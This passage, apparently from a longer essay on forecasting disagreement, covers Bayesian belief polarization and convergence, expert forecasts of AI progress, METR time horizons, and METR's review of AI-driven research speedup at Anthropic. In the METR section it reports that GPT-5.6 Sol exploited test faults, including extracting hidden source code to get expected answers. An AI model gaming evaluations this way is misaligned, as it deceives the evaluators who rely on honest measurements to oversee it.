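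The agents still disagreed. Some approved analyses found that people who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely, while others found that their views fit less closely. The differences came from ordinary choices, such as how many factors to adjust for and whether to combine surveys from different years.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed the results only modestly. Telling them to search for an analysis that supported it had a much larger effect. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on the TV news question and 66 on the coding trial between the most sceptical instructions and the strongest encouragement to search. The auditor rejected 57 percent of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23 percent of those with neutral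 instructions, which narrowed the gap in support but didn't close it.

These results fit the human experiments, in which analysts' prior beliefs had little connection with their findings. An honest analyst who expects a certain answer seems to distort the results less than one who keeps trying analyses until that answer appears. One weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts, and its analyses were rejected least often (18 percent). It may have been the best analyst, or it may have been lenient toward work that resembled its own.

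Precise instructions reduced the disagreement. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the football project, the new estimates clustered around that team's result.

A written method can leave out choices that nobody noticed making. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from the agents' work fell outside the categories that Bertran and colleagues had prepared, and that at least one such choice changed a conclusion. Some unnoticed choices are mistakes. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on a single task and found that some left out files or read years differently. Two people whose estimates differ should rule out such errors before looking for a deeper reason.

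### When the same evidence moves people apart

The same evidence can change people's estimates by different amounts, or lead people who started with the same estimate to different ones. It can also make two people who already disagree more confident in their opposing views, which psychologists call belief polarization. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that Bayes' rule sometimes requires this, though many psychologists have treated it as a clear sign of irrationality.

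In one hypothetical example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that White is winning. Alice believes that Smith is playing White and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob believes that Smith is playing Black and concludes that Jones is. If Alice already favoured Smith and Bob already favoured Jones, both are now more confident.

The example works because a further belief, about who is playing White, affects what people infer from the board. Without a further belief like this, Bayes' rule can't produce polarization. Two people who agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis have the same likelihood ratio, so they must update in the same direction whatever their priors. Nadia and Tom can differ about the battery company because they have different beliefs about why firms make announcements.

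Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident in their original view.

Suppose Alice gives deterrence an 80 percent chance but sees only a 20 percent chance that most experts agree with her. She also thinks experts' opinions can bias research, so that a study finds the truth 90 percent of the time if the experts are right but only 50 percent of the time if they are wrong. The chance that the first of two studies supports deterrence and the second doesn't is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the experts are wrong and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if they are right. Conflicting results are therefore a sign that the experts are wrong.

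For Alice, experts who are wrong are probably experts who deny deterrence. The calculation is:

- if the death penalty deters crime, 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.218
- if it doesn't, 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.122

The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, and her estimate rises from 80 to 88 percent. Bob initially gives deterrence a 20 percent chance and thinks most experts accept it. The same reasoning lowers his estimate to 12 percent.

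Nobody knows whether the people in the 1979 experiment thought this way, and Jern and colleagues don't claim that they did. They argue that the results can't prove irrationality without information about what else people believed. They also generated thousands of random sets of beliefs in which polarization was possible, and it occurred in 4.8 to 11.7 percent of them. Polarization therefore doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers, but these percentages don't show how common it is in real life.

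To control what people believed, one experiment showed 417 participants a chart of how common four diseases were, then two conflicting test results. Participants judged which of two classes the patient's disease belonged to. In one group, one of the results pointed to a rare disease and was probably wrong, so participants should have become more certain of their first judgement. When reminded that the tests couldn't both be right, 43 percent became more certain, compared with 22 percent of a control group for whom the results should have cancelled out. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less certain. Participants moved in the direction predicted by Bayes' rule more often than chance would explain, but many did not.

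### Motivated reasoning

The more common explanation of polarization is that people reason toward the conclusions they want. Dorst's *Why Rational People Polarize* lists the habits psychologists usually blame: people interpret mixed evidence as supporting their own side, look for arguments that confirm what they already think, and become more confident in opinions their group shares.

Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that it can be reasonable to doubt a study with a surprising result. They objected that their participants then used the evidence they had discounted to strengthen the belief that had led them to discount it. In the calculation above, Alice does this without breaking any rule, but she also allows that the unfavourable study may be right. If she ignored that study and counted only the favourable one, she would reach 93 percent instead of 88. Motivated reasoners can make this mistake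 even when their doubts about a study are sensible.

In the 1979 results, the confidence of supporters who read the favourable study first rose further after they read the unfavourable one. This is hard to explain without some bias, because the models Jern and colleagues built predict a drop. But the rise was small, and the original report didn't include the figures needed to tell whether it was more than chance.

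Whether a person can predict the direction in which their own view will move gives a better test. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Alice passes. Before reading the two studies, she would expect these outcomes:

| Results of the two studies | Chance | Alice's new estimate |
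|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 30% | 96% |
| One of each | 40% | 88% |
| Both unfavourable | 30% | 54% |

The average of her estimates in the three cases, weighted by the chance of each case, is 80 percent, which is where she started. Someone whose estimate would rise in all three cases would fail the test.

People can often predict how their opinions will change. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, notes that they sort themselves into like-minded groups, which makes their beliefs drift in foreseeable directions. Suppose someone gives a policy a 60 percent chance of working and expects that a year among enthusiastic new colleagues will raise this to 75. The estimate should already be 75 percent if the colleagues will provide good reasons, and should still be 60 after the year if they will only provide pressure. Explanations like that of Jern and colleagues rely on the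 standard Bayesian assumptions, so they can't show that a predictable change is rational. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can be rational, but only if we give up some of those assumptions.

### Whether more evidence brings agreement

If people disagreed only because they had different priors, they could expect more evidence to end the disagreement. The table shows how the estimates of the two people who started at 10 and 50 percent change as they receive independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4.

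| Pieces of evidence | Started at 10% | Started at 50% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| 1 | 31% | 80% | 49 |
| 2 | 64% | 94% | 30 |
| 3 | 88% | 98.5% | 11 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 0.8 |

Savage proved a general version of this in the 1950s. Suppose two people consider the same finite list of hypotheses, give each a prior above zero, and agree on how likely each observation is under each hypothesis. If they keep getting independent observations that can distinguish the hypotheses, their probabilities for the true one will almost certainly approach 100 percent. A person who starts at zero on the true hypothesis will stay there, which is the reason for Cromwell's rule.

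In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a broader theorem about two people who agree on which events have zero probability. It doesn't require independent observations or an agreed list of hypotheses. Each person can be certain, given their own probabilities, that the two sets of predictions about future observations will become as close as they like.

The condition is stricter than it sounds because it covers an endless series of observations. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 50 percent of the time, and another is certain that the figure is 60 percent. Both accept that any result of the next thousand tosses is possible, but each rules out the other's long-run frequency, so they will go on predicting 50 and 60 percent forever.

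The theorems also set no limit on how long agreement will take. Even when the conditions hold, people forecasting a single election or a new technology may see the outcome long before their estimates converge. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns predictions of what people will observe, so they may still disagree indefinitely about what causes the observations.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed how much estimates from the same data can differ. In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning*, they drop the assumption that people know how often each kind of evidence appears under each hypothesis.

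Suppose the battery company reports monthly, and Nadia and Tom both know that a company issues upbeat reports in 70 percent of months if it will succeed and 40 percent if it will fail. Each upbeat report then multiplies both their estimates of the odds of success by 70/40, or 1.75, and each gloomy one halves them (30/60). After enough reports, their estimates will agree.

Now suppose they aren't sure how often either kind of company issues upbeat reports. Over several years, about 70 percent of the reports are upbeat. Nadia thinks a long-run rate of 70 percent is three times as likely for a company that will succeed as for one that will fail. Tom thinks it is half as likely for a company that will succeed, because struggling companies exaggerate. Further reports can only pin down the 70 percent rate more exactly, and they already agree on that rate. If both started at a 40 percent chance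 of success, Nadia ends up near 67 percent and Tom near 25, just as they did after a single announcement. They also agree that next month's report has a 70 percent chance of being upbeat, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires.

Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that, in some cases, even a tiny amount of uncertainty about how to read the evidence leaves a substantial disagreement after an unlimited number of observations. To settle their disagreement, Nadia and Tom need a different kind of evidence, such as a record of what happened to earlier companies whose reports were upbeat 70 percent of the time.

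## Forecasts of AI progress made from shared evidence

A record of earlier cases could settle Nadia and Tom's disagreement, but AI forecasters have no such record because no earlier technology did research by itself. Each forecaster has to judge how much a new test result or company announcement matters. Many have published their reasons as well as their figures, so readers can see where they disagree.

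### One question, 277 experts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven famous problems in mathematics. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them. In August and September of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve another Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve it, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of the 277 who took part in that round:

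| By | A quarter of experts said at most | Median | A quarter said at least | A tenth said at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

The lowest tenth of the experts gave AI only about a 10 percent chance by 2040. Odds of 19:1 (95 percent) are 171 times odds of 1:9 (10 percent). An expert with one of these estimates would need 22 decibans of evidence to reach the other, more than it takes to move from 50 to 99 percent.

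Profession doesn't explain the spread. Computer scientists, economists, people in industry and think-tank researchers gave similar medians, as did 58 superforecasters (people selected for accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,000 members of the public.

### How the two camps read the same facts

In their written reasons, many experts who gave high figures relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. Most experts with low figures either didn't mention the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was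 very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

AI systems had also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The high camp took this as a sign of rapid improvement that would probably continue. A mathematician in the low camp replied that Olympiad problems are set for gifted school students to solve in an afternoon with known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a career on a Millennium problem. Both camps accepted the result but disagreed about how large a likelihood ratio to assign it.

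The camps also disagreed about what such a solution would require. High forecasters pointed out that mathematics has a clear structure and that people can check a proof. They expected better versions of existing models, with specialised tools and human help, to be enough. Low forecasters thought the problems needed new concepts, and often a new kind of AI to find them. A few added that training a model to surpass human experts might be a different task from training it to match them, since developers need problems they can grade.

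Low forecasters were much more likely to use a base rate. Many noted that only one of the seven problems had fallen in 25 years. But even this simple fact gives more than one base rate. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who is also a co-author of LEAP's research, explained his own forecast to Reynolds, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the prize, by his reckoning about 100 years old on average. On that view, mathematicians have solved one problem in roughly 700 years of work, counting a year for each problem. If solutions arrive at random at a steady rate, the two ways of counting give very different chances that anyone will solve another:

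| Way of counting | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| One solution in 25 years | 19% | 46% |
| One solution in 700 problem-years, with six problems left | 4% | 12% |

The first row is close to the panel's median for 2030, and the second is close to the figure the lowest tenth gave for 2040. Neither row includes an adjustment for AI. Most high forecasters either didn't engage with base rates or argued that AI had made them obsolete.

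Modest differences at each step can produce a large gap. Suppose two experts both start at 20 percent for 2030, or odds of 1:4. One thinks Hassabis's statement is three times as likely if AI will succeed as if it won't, and the medals twice as likely. Her odds rise to 6:4, or 60 percent. The other uses ratios of 1.2 and 1.1 and ends up at about 25 percent. The first expert may have counted some evidence twice, because the medals and the statement could both reflect the same improvement in mathematical AI.

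### What would count as a solution

Some of the disagreement was about what counts as "solved" rather than about mathematics or AI. The Clay Institute accepts a solution only if a suitable outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. Mayland counted a problem as solved only once the institute had accepted the solution. A solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025 to meet that definition by the end of 2027, so he gave that outcome only a 2 percent chance. In the one case so far, the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the award.

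Forecasters also interpreted "substantially assist" differently. Under LEAP's rules, five expert mathematicians would have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. Forecasters with low estimates tended to apply this standard strictly, while those with high estimates tended to count any meaningful help.

Experts who differ in these ways can still give the same figure. Suppose one expert gives AI a 50 percent chance of solving a problem by the end of 2028 and, if it does, a 40 percent chance that the Clay Institute will recognise the solution by 2030, which makes 20 percent overall. Another ignores the institute's rules and also says 20 percent, but because they doubt that AI can solve the problem. If AI solves it in 2026, the first expert should move to about 40 percent and the second to nearly 100.

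Mayland's forecasts were 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040, and Hassabis's statement influenced them most. Mayland suspected that some panelists had never seen the statement, and that the prize rules might have lowered others' forecasts to the median of about 20 percent for 2030.

He also thought he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it. This didn't necessarily mean he should already have raised his estimate from 40 percent. If he saw a 70 percent chance of later rising to 50 percent and a 30 percent chance of falling to about 17 percent, his later estimates would still average 40 percent.

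### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

Work with AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The first solution came about 20 months after Hassabis suggested that one might take 18 months. Experts who discounted his suggestion because company leaders exaggerate followed a sensible general rule, but it gave the wrong result here.

Few forecasters expected a solution so soon. Seventeen people had answered a question on Metaculus (2024) about when an AI system would settle a Millennium problem independently and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before the first solution, their median forecast was December 2035, and they gave a 26.5 percent chance to a date before 2030. The question was stricter than LEAP's because it excluded work in which people played a part, and 17 forecasters are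 a small group.

If LEAP's question depends on the Clay Institute's decision, it can't have resolved as "yes" yet, because a solution published in September 2026 can't meet the two-year rule before September 2028. The 2027 version should therefore resolve as "no", even though the mathematics was finished more than a year before the deadline. For the 2030 version, the institute would have a little over two years to act after the two-year wait, and a delay as long as the one for the Poincaré conjecture would run into 2033.

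An expert who gave 2 percent for 2027 because of the prize rules made an excellent forecast. Another who gave 2 percent because they believed AI couldn't do such mathematics will get the same score despite bad reasoning. The two solutions are strong evidence against the view that AI would need decades to solve these problems, but much weaker evidence against a low forecast for 2027 or 2030 based on the prize rules.

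### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR's time horizon gives forecasters a new number every few months, whereas a prize problem gives only a yes or no after a long wait. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff run an agent six times on each task and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

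Suppose an agent's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. If the odds are 1:1 on four-hour tasks, they are 2:1 on two-hour tasks and 4:1 on one-hour tasks. The agent then has a 50 percent horizon of four hours and an 80 percent horizon of one hour, so two people can correctly quote very different horizons for it if they use different success rates.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they would take a person. A two-hour task would take two hours for a skilled newcomer with little knowledge of the project, and agents usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being even on each one. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

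Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these rounded values, in which GPT-5's is higher:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. But METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The recent doubling time would be nearly five months at 5 hours and about two months at 66. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

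The margin is so wide because the strongest models solve most of the tasks, which leaves few hard ones to show where their limit is. METR (2026) lists 228 tasks in the current set, 31 of which take eight hours or more. It measured how long people needed for only five of those 31. METR has warned since May 2026 that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

The way METR treats cheating can matter even more than the number of tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The same runs produced three estimates:

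| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range of reliable measurement |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR originally estimated the trend as a doubling every seven months, and at that rate a 24-fold increase takes more than two and a half years. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores and on the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

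### Disagreement about the trend

Forecasters who trust the series still have to decide how to extend it. METR found that exponential growth fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It saw no sign of a slowdown that would justify using a curve that levels off. But the early part of such a curve looks like exponential growth, so forecasters can't tell from the data whether or where the trend will flatten.

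A total can grow faster even when none of its parts does. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising.

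Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes from 10 to 37, then to 181 and then to 1,243. The total grows 3.7-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.9-fold, although each company's growth rate stays the same. Someone forecasting from the total would expect further acceleration, while someone who looked at the companies separately would ask how long the faster one could keep growing tenfold.

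### Disagreement about what the trend implies

People can also agree about a trend and disagree about what it will lead to. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates this from disagreement about the trend itself in an analysis of forecasts for 2025. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, people who expected AI to reach roughly human level before 2030 forecast higher scores than people who expected it later, so the two groups disagreed about the trend. But someone can expect fast progress on tests and still think human-level AI is far off, because they consider the tests a poor measure of progress toward it.

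Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Mechanize, a company Ege Erdil co-founded. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has called METR's series the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes that endorsement and rejects it. He argues that we can learn almost nothing from the series about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. A computer can score all the tasks, none involves working with other agents, and mistakes have severe consequences in only a few, whereas real jobs often differ in all three ways. He also objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that the first results were evidence against the most aggressive forecasts,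 and that many readers were wrong to conclude from them that AI would replace most office workers within five years.

METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. It says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't allow AI to automate all jobs, and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer scores it. Witkin goes further and says it is hard to name anything of substance that the series measures. That seems too strong, since models with longer horizons can do harder programming work. The objection is much stronger against using the series to predict when jobs other than programming will be automated.

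A simple calculation separates the two kinds of disagreement. Start from the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI could automate most research once its horizon reaches a month of full-time work, or 167 hours, and another would wait for a decade of work, or 20,000 hours. The date then depends on both the required horizon and the doubling time:

| Required horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
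|---|---|---|
| One month of work | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Ten years of work | September 2029 | May 2032 |

The columns differ in the trend, and the rows differ in what the forecaster thinks the trend implies. Better measurements could settle the doubling time without settling the required horizon.

Neither change moves the date close to 2050. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the work that matters most has a horizon 1,000 times shorter than METR's software tasks, closing the gap takes ten more doublings, or nearly six years at seven months each. That moves the latest date in the table to early 2038. A forecaster who expects AGI (artificial general intelligence, which people define in different ways) in 2050 must therefore expect the trend to slow sharply or think that the main obstacles lie outside what the series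 measures.

### What LEAP's panel forecast in 2026

LEAP asked about the same series in its eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest 80 percent horizon when the wave began was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours.

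Both figures are almost exactly what a doubling every seven months would produce. At that pace, the 80 percent horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the panel's median forecast for that milestone was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent in the way one person's forecasts would be, but the gap suggests that many experts expected the trend to continue for a few months and then slow.

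Before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This single release brought the horizon most of the way to the level that the median expert expected for a date nearly eight months later. This is good evidence that the short-range forecasts were too low, but weaker evidence about 2030, since one large jump doesn't show how often such jumps will come.

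The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The definition required a commercial system that could outperform a strong professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. If the panel did agree by then, the median expert expected it to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

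The 2050 date is a median that assumes AGI arrives this century, so it leaves out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Interpolating between the last two puts the overall median at about 2057. Comparing 2050 with a friend's unconditional median of 2040 therefore understates the disagreement by about seven years.

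In the summer of 2025, the panel had also forecast AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the panelists who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people barely changed their forecasts. Among all participants, 15 percent raised theirs by more than one level and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one. They could all follow the same public news about AI during the nine months between the two forecasts.

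### Different medians, overlapping forecasts

A median year gives a misleading picture of how much two people disagree, because each of them also gives some chance to much earlier and much later dates. Suppose Nadia's median for AGI is 2035, and compare her forecast with the one from LEAP's experts, assuming in both cases that AGI arrives this century:

| Arrival of AGI | Nadia | LEAP's experts | Smaller of the two |
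|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| 2051 to 2065 | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| After 2065 | 10% | 25% | 10% |

The last column adds up to 65 percent, which is the overlap between the two forecasts. Narrower periods would probably reduce this overlap, since Nadia expects AGI early in the first period and the experts may not. Still, the two forecasts share most of their probability even though their medians are 15 years apart.

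Even the arrival of AGI might not show clearly who had the better forecast. If it came in 2045, that would be only about 1.7 times as likely under the experts' forecast as under Nadia's (25 divided by 15). If it came by 2039, the ratio would be 2.4 in Nadia's favour. Both would be weaker evidence than the applicant's phone call, which had a ratio of 4.

A government that wants to be ready if there is at least a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 has reason to prepare whether it believes Nadia or the experts. Their disagreement would matter more to someone deciding whether to start a ten-year training course, who might choose differently at 60 percent than at 25 percent.

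### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

Forecasters who use METR's series can all look at the same chart. But when Anthropic and METR published different accounts in 2026 of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, outsiders could not see most of the data behind them.

In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read a private version of that report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said that its overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than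 "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two organisations hardly disagreed about the number, but a public reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have pictured 1.3 or 1.5.

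METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in the company's February report, finding that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. It objected in particular to the small sample and the framing of the questions in a survey of how staff used AI.

For its main assessment, METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about 15 people and examining results from the company's unreleased models. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as concluding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

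Several estimates were in circulation by then, and they didn't all measure the same thing:

| Estimate | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's document on Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | The company's estimate about six weeks earlier |
| Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Scores before METR added newer unreleased models |
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 (margin 1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
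| METR's wider calculation | 1.4 | Models from all developers |
| Anthropic's staff | About 12 | Their own estimates of their productivity with AI |

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from the data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that it had included models Anthropic hadn't yet launched. Someone with data on only the public models could not have made the same calculation.

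The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The teams with the football data had the same problem, but here most other analysts can't rerun the calculation.

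The estimated acceleration also depends on the starting period. A factor of 1.9 means that an index of test scores that used to rise by 10 points a year now rises by 19. METR acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 14 points a year, a rise of 19 is an acceleration of only about 1.4. The tests also cover tasks that are easy to check, so the index could overstate the improvement in other kinds of work.

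Staff estimates are even less certain. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the most capable internal model said in informal polls that they thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster worker doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. If AI makes one half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

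Researchers inside METR disagreed too. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

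How much the assessment surprised people depended on what they had expected. Zvi writes that METR's team hadn't foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Zvi changed his view only slightly because he had already expected something similar, so his smaller change doesn't mean he gave the report less weight than Greenblatt or METR did. He also considers the result several months ahead of *AI 2027*'s schedule.

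Most readers have to judge the conclusion without much of its evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from METR's report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

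Full access to the evidence wouldn't have removed the uncertainty. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it.

An outsider can treat METR's conclusion as evidence and estimate how often METR would reach it if it were wrong. Suppose two readers both start with a 30 percent chance that Anthropic's progress has sped up by at least half. One thinks METR would report "about twice" 80 percent of the time if progress had sped up that much and 20 percent of the time if it hadn't. Her likelihood ratio is 4, so her estimate rises to 63 percent. The other worries that METR depended on data the company chose and on easily checked tasks, so he puts the second figure at 40 percent. His ratio is 2, and his estimate rises to 46 percent.

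## Finding out what a disagreement is about

The two readers of METR's assessment could trace their disagreement to one number because each had worked out every step. Most people compare only their final figures, which can differ because of a definition, a date, or one stage of a long argument. Four checks help to find the cause, and the cheapest come first:

1. Ask whether both people are answering the same question.
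2. Change the time span and the outcome, and see whether the gap changes.
3. Split both forecasts into parts and compare the parts.
4. Look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the larger question.

### The same words, different questions

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive often mean different things by it. LEAP's 2026 definition covered nearly all non-physical work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI that does tasks better than the vast majority of current workers, especially in white-collar jobs. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) asked about "powerful AI", which outperforms people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive domains. None of these definitions requires robots, but a Metaculus question about the first general AI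 system includes a test in which the AI must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari.

Suppose Nadia gives AGI a 60 percent chance by 2035 and Tom gives it 25 percent. Nadia means an AI that can do office work, while Tom also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. Tom gives office work alone a 50 percent chance, and if that happens, he gives robots an even chance of catching up by 2035. The difference in definitions therefore accounts for 25 of the 35 points between them, and the other 10 are a disagreement about office work.

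Asking one person both questions works better than comparing two surveys. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median date for AI outperforming people at *all* tasks was 2047. That is three years earlier than the LEAP experts' median for non-physical work alone, even though a harder definition should give a later date. Different people answered the two surveys at different times, and those differences can easily affect the median date more than the definition does.

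People can even misunderstand what kind of number a forecast gives. In 2025 LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario as closest to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. The institute then corrected its report to say the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

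Two experts could both answer 23 percent and still disagree about how likely "rapid" is to get the most votes. One might be sure that the panel will split, with 23 percent choosing "rapid", and so put its chance of getting the most votes at about zero. The other might see a 25 percent chance that 92 percent of the panel will choose it and a 75 percent chance that nobody will. That also averages 23 percent, but it gives "rapid" a 25 percent chance of getting the most votes.

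### Changing the time span and the outcome

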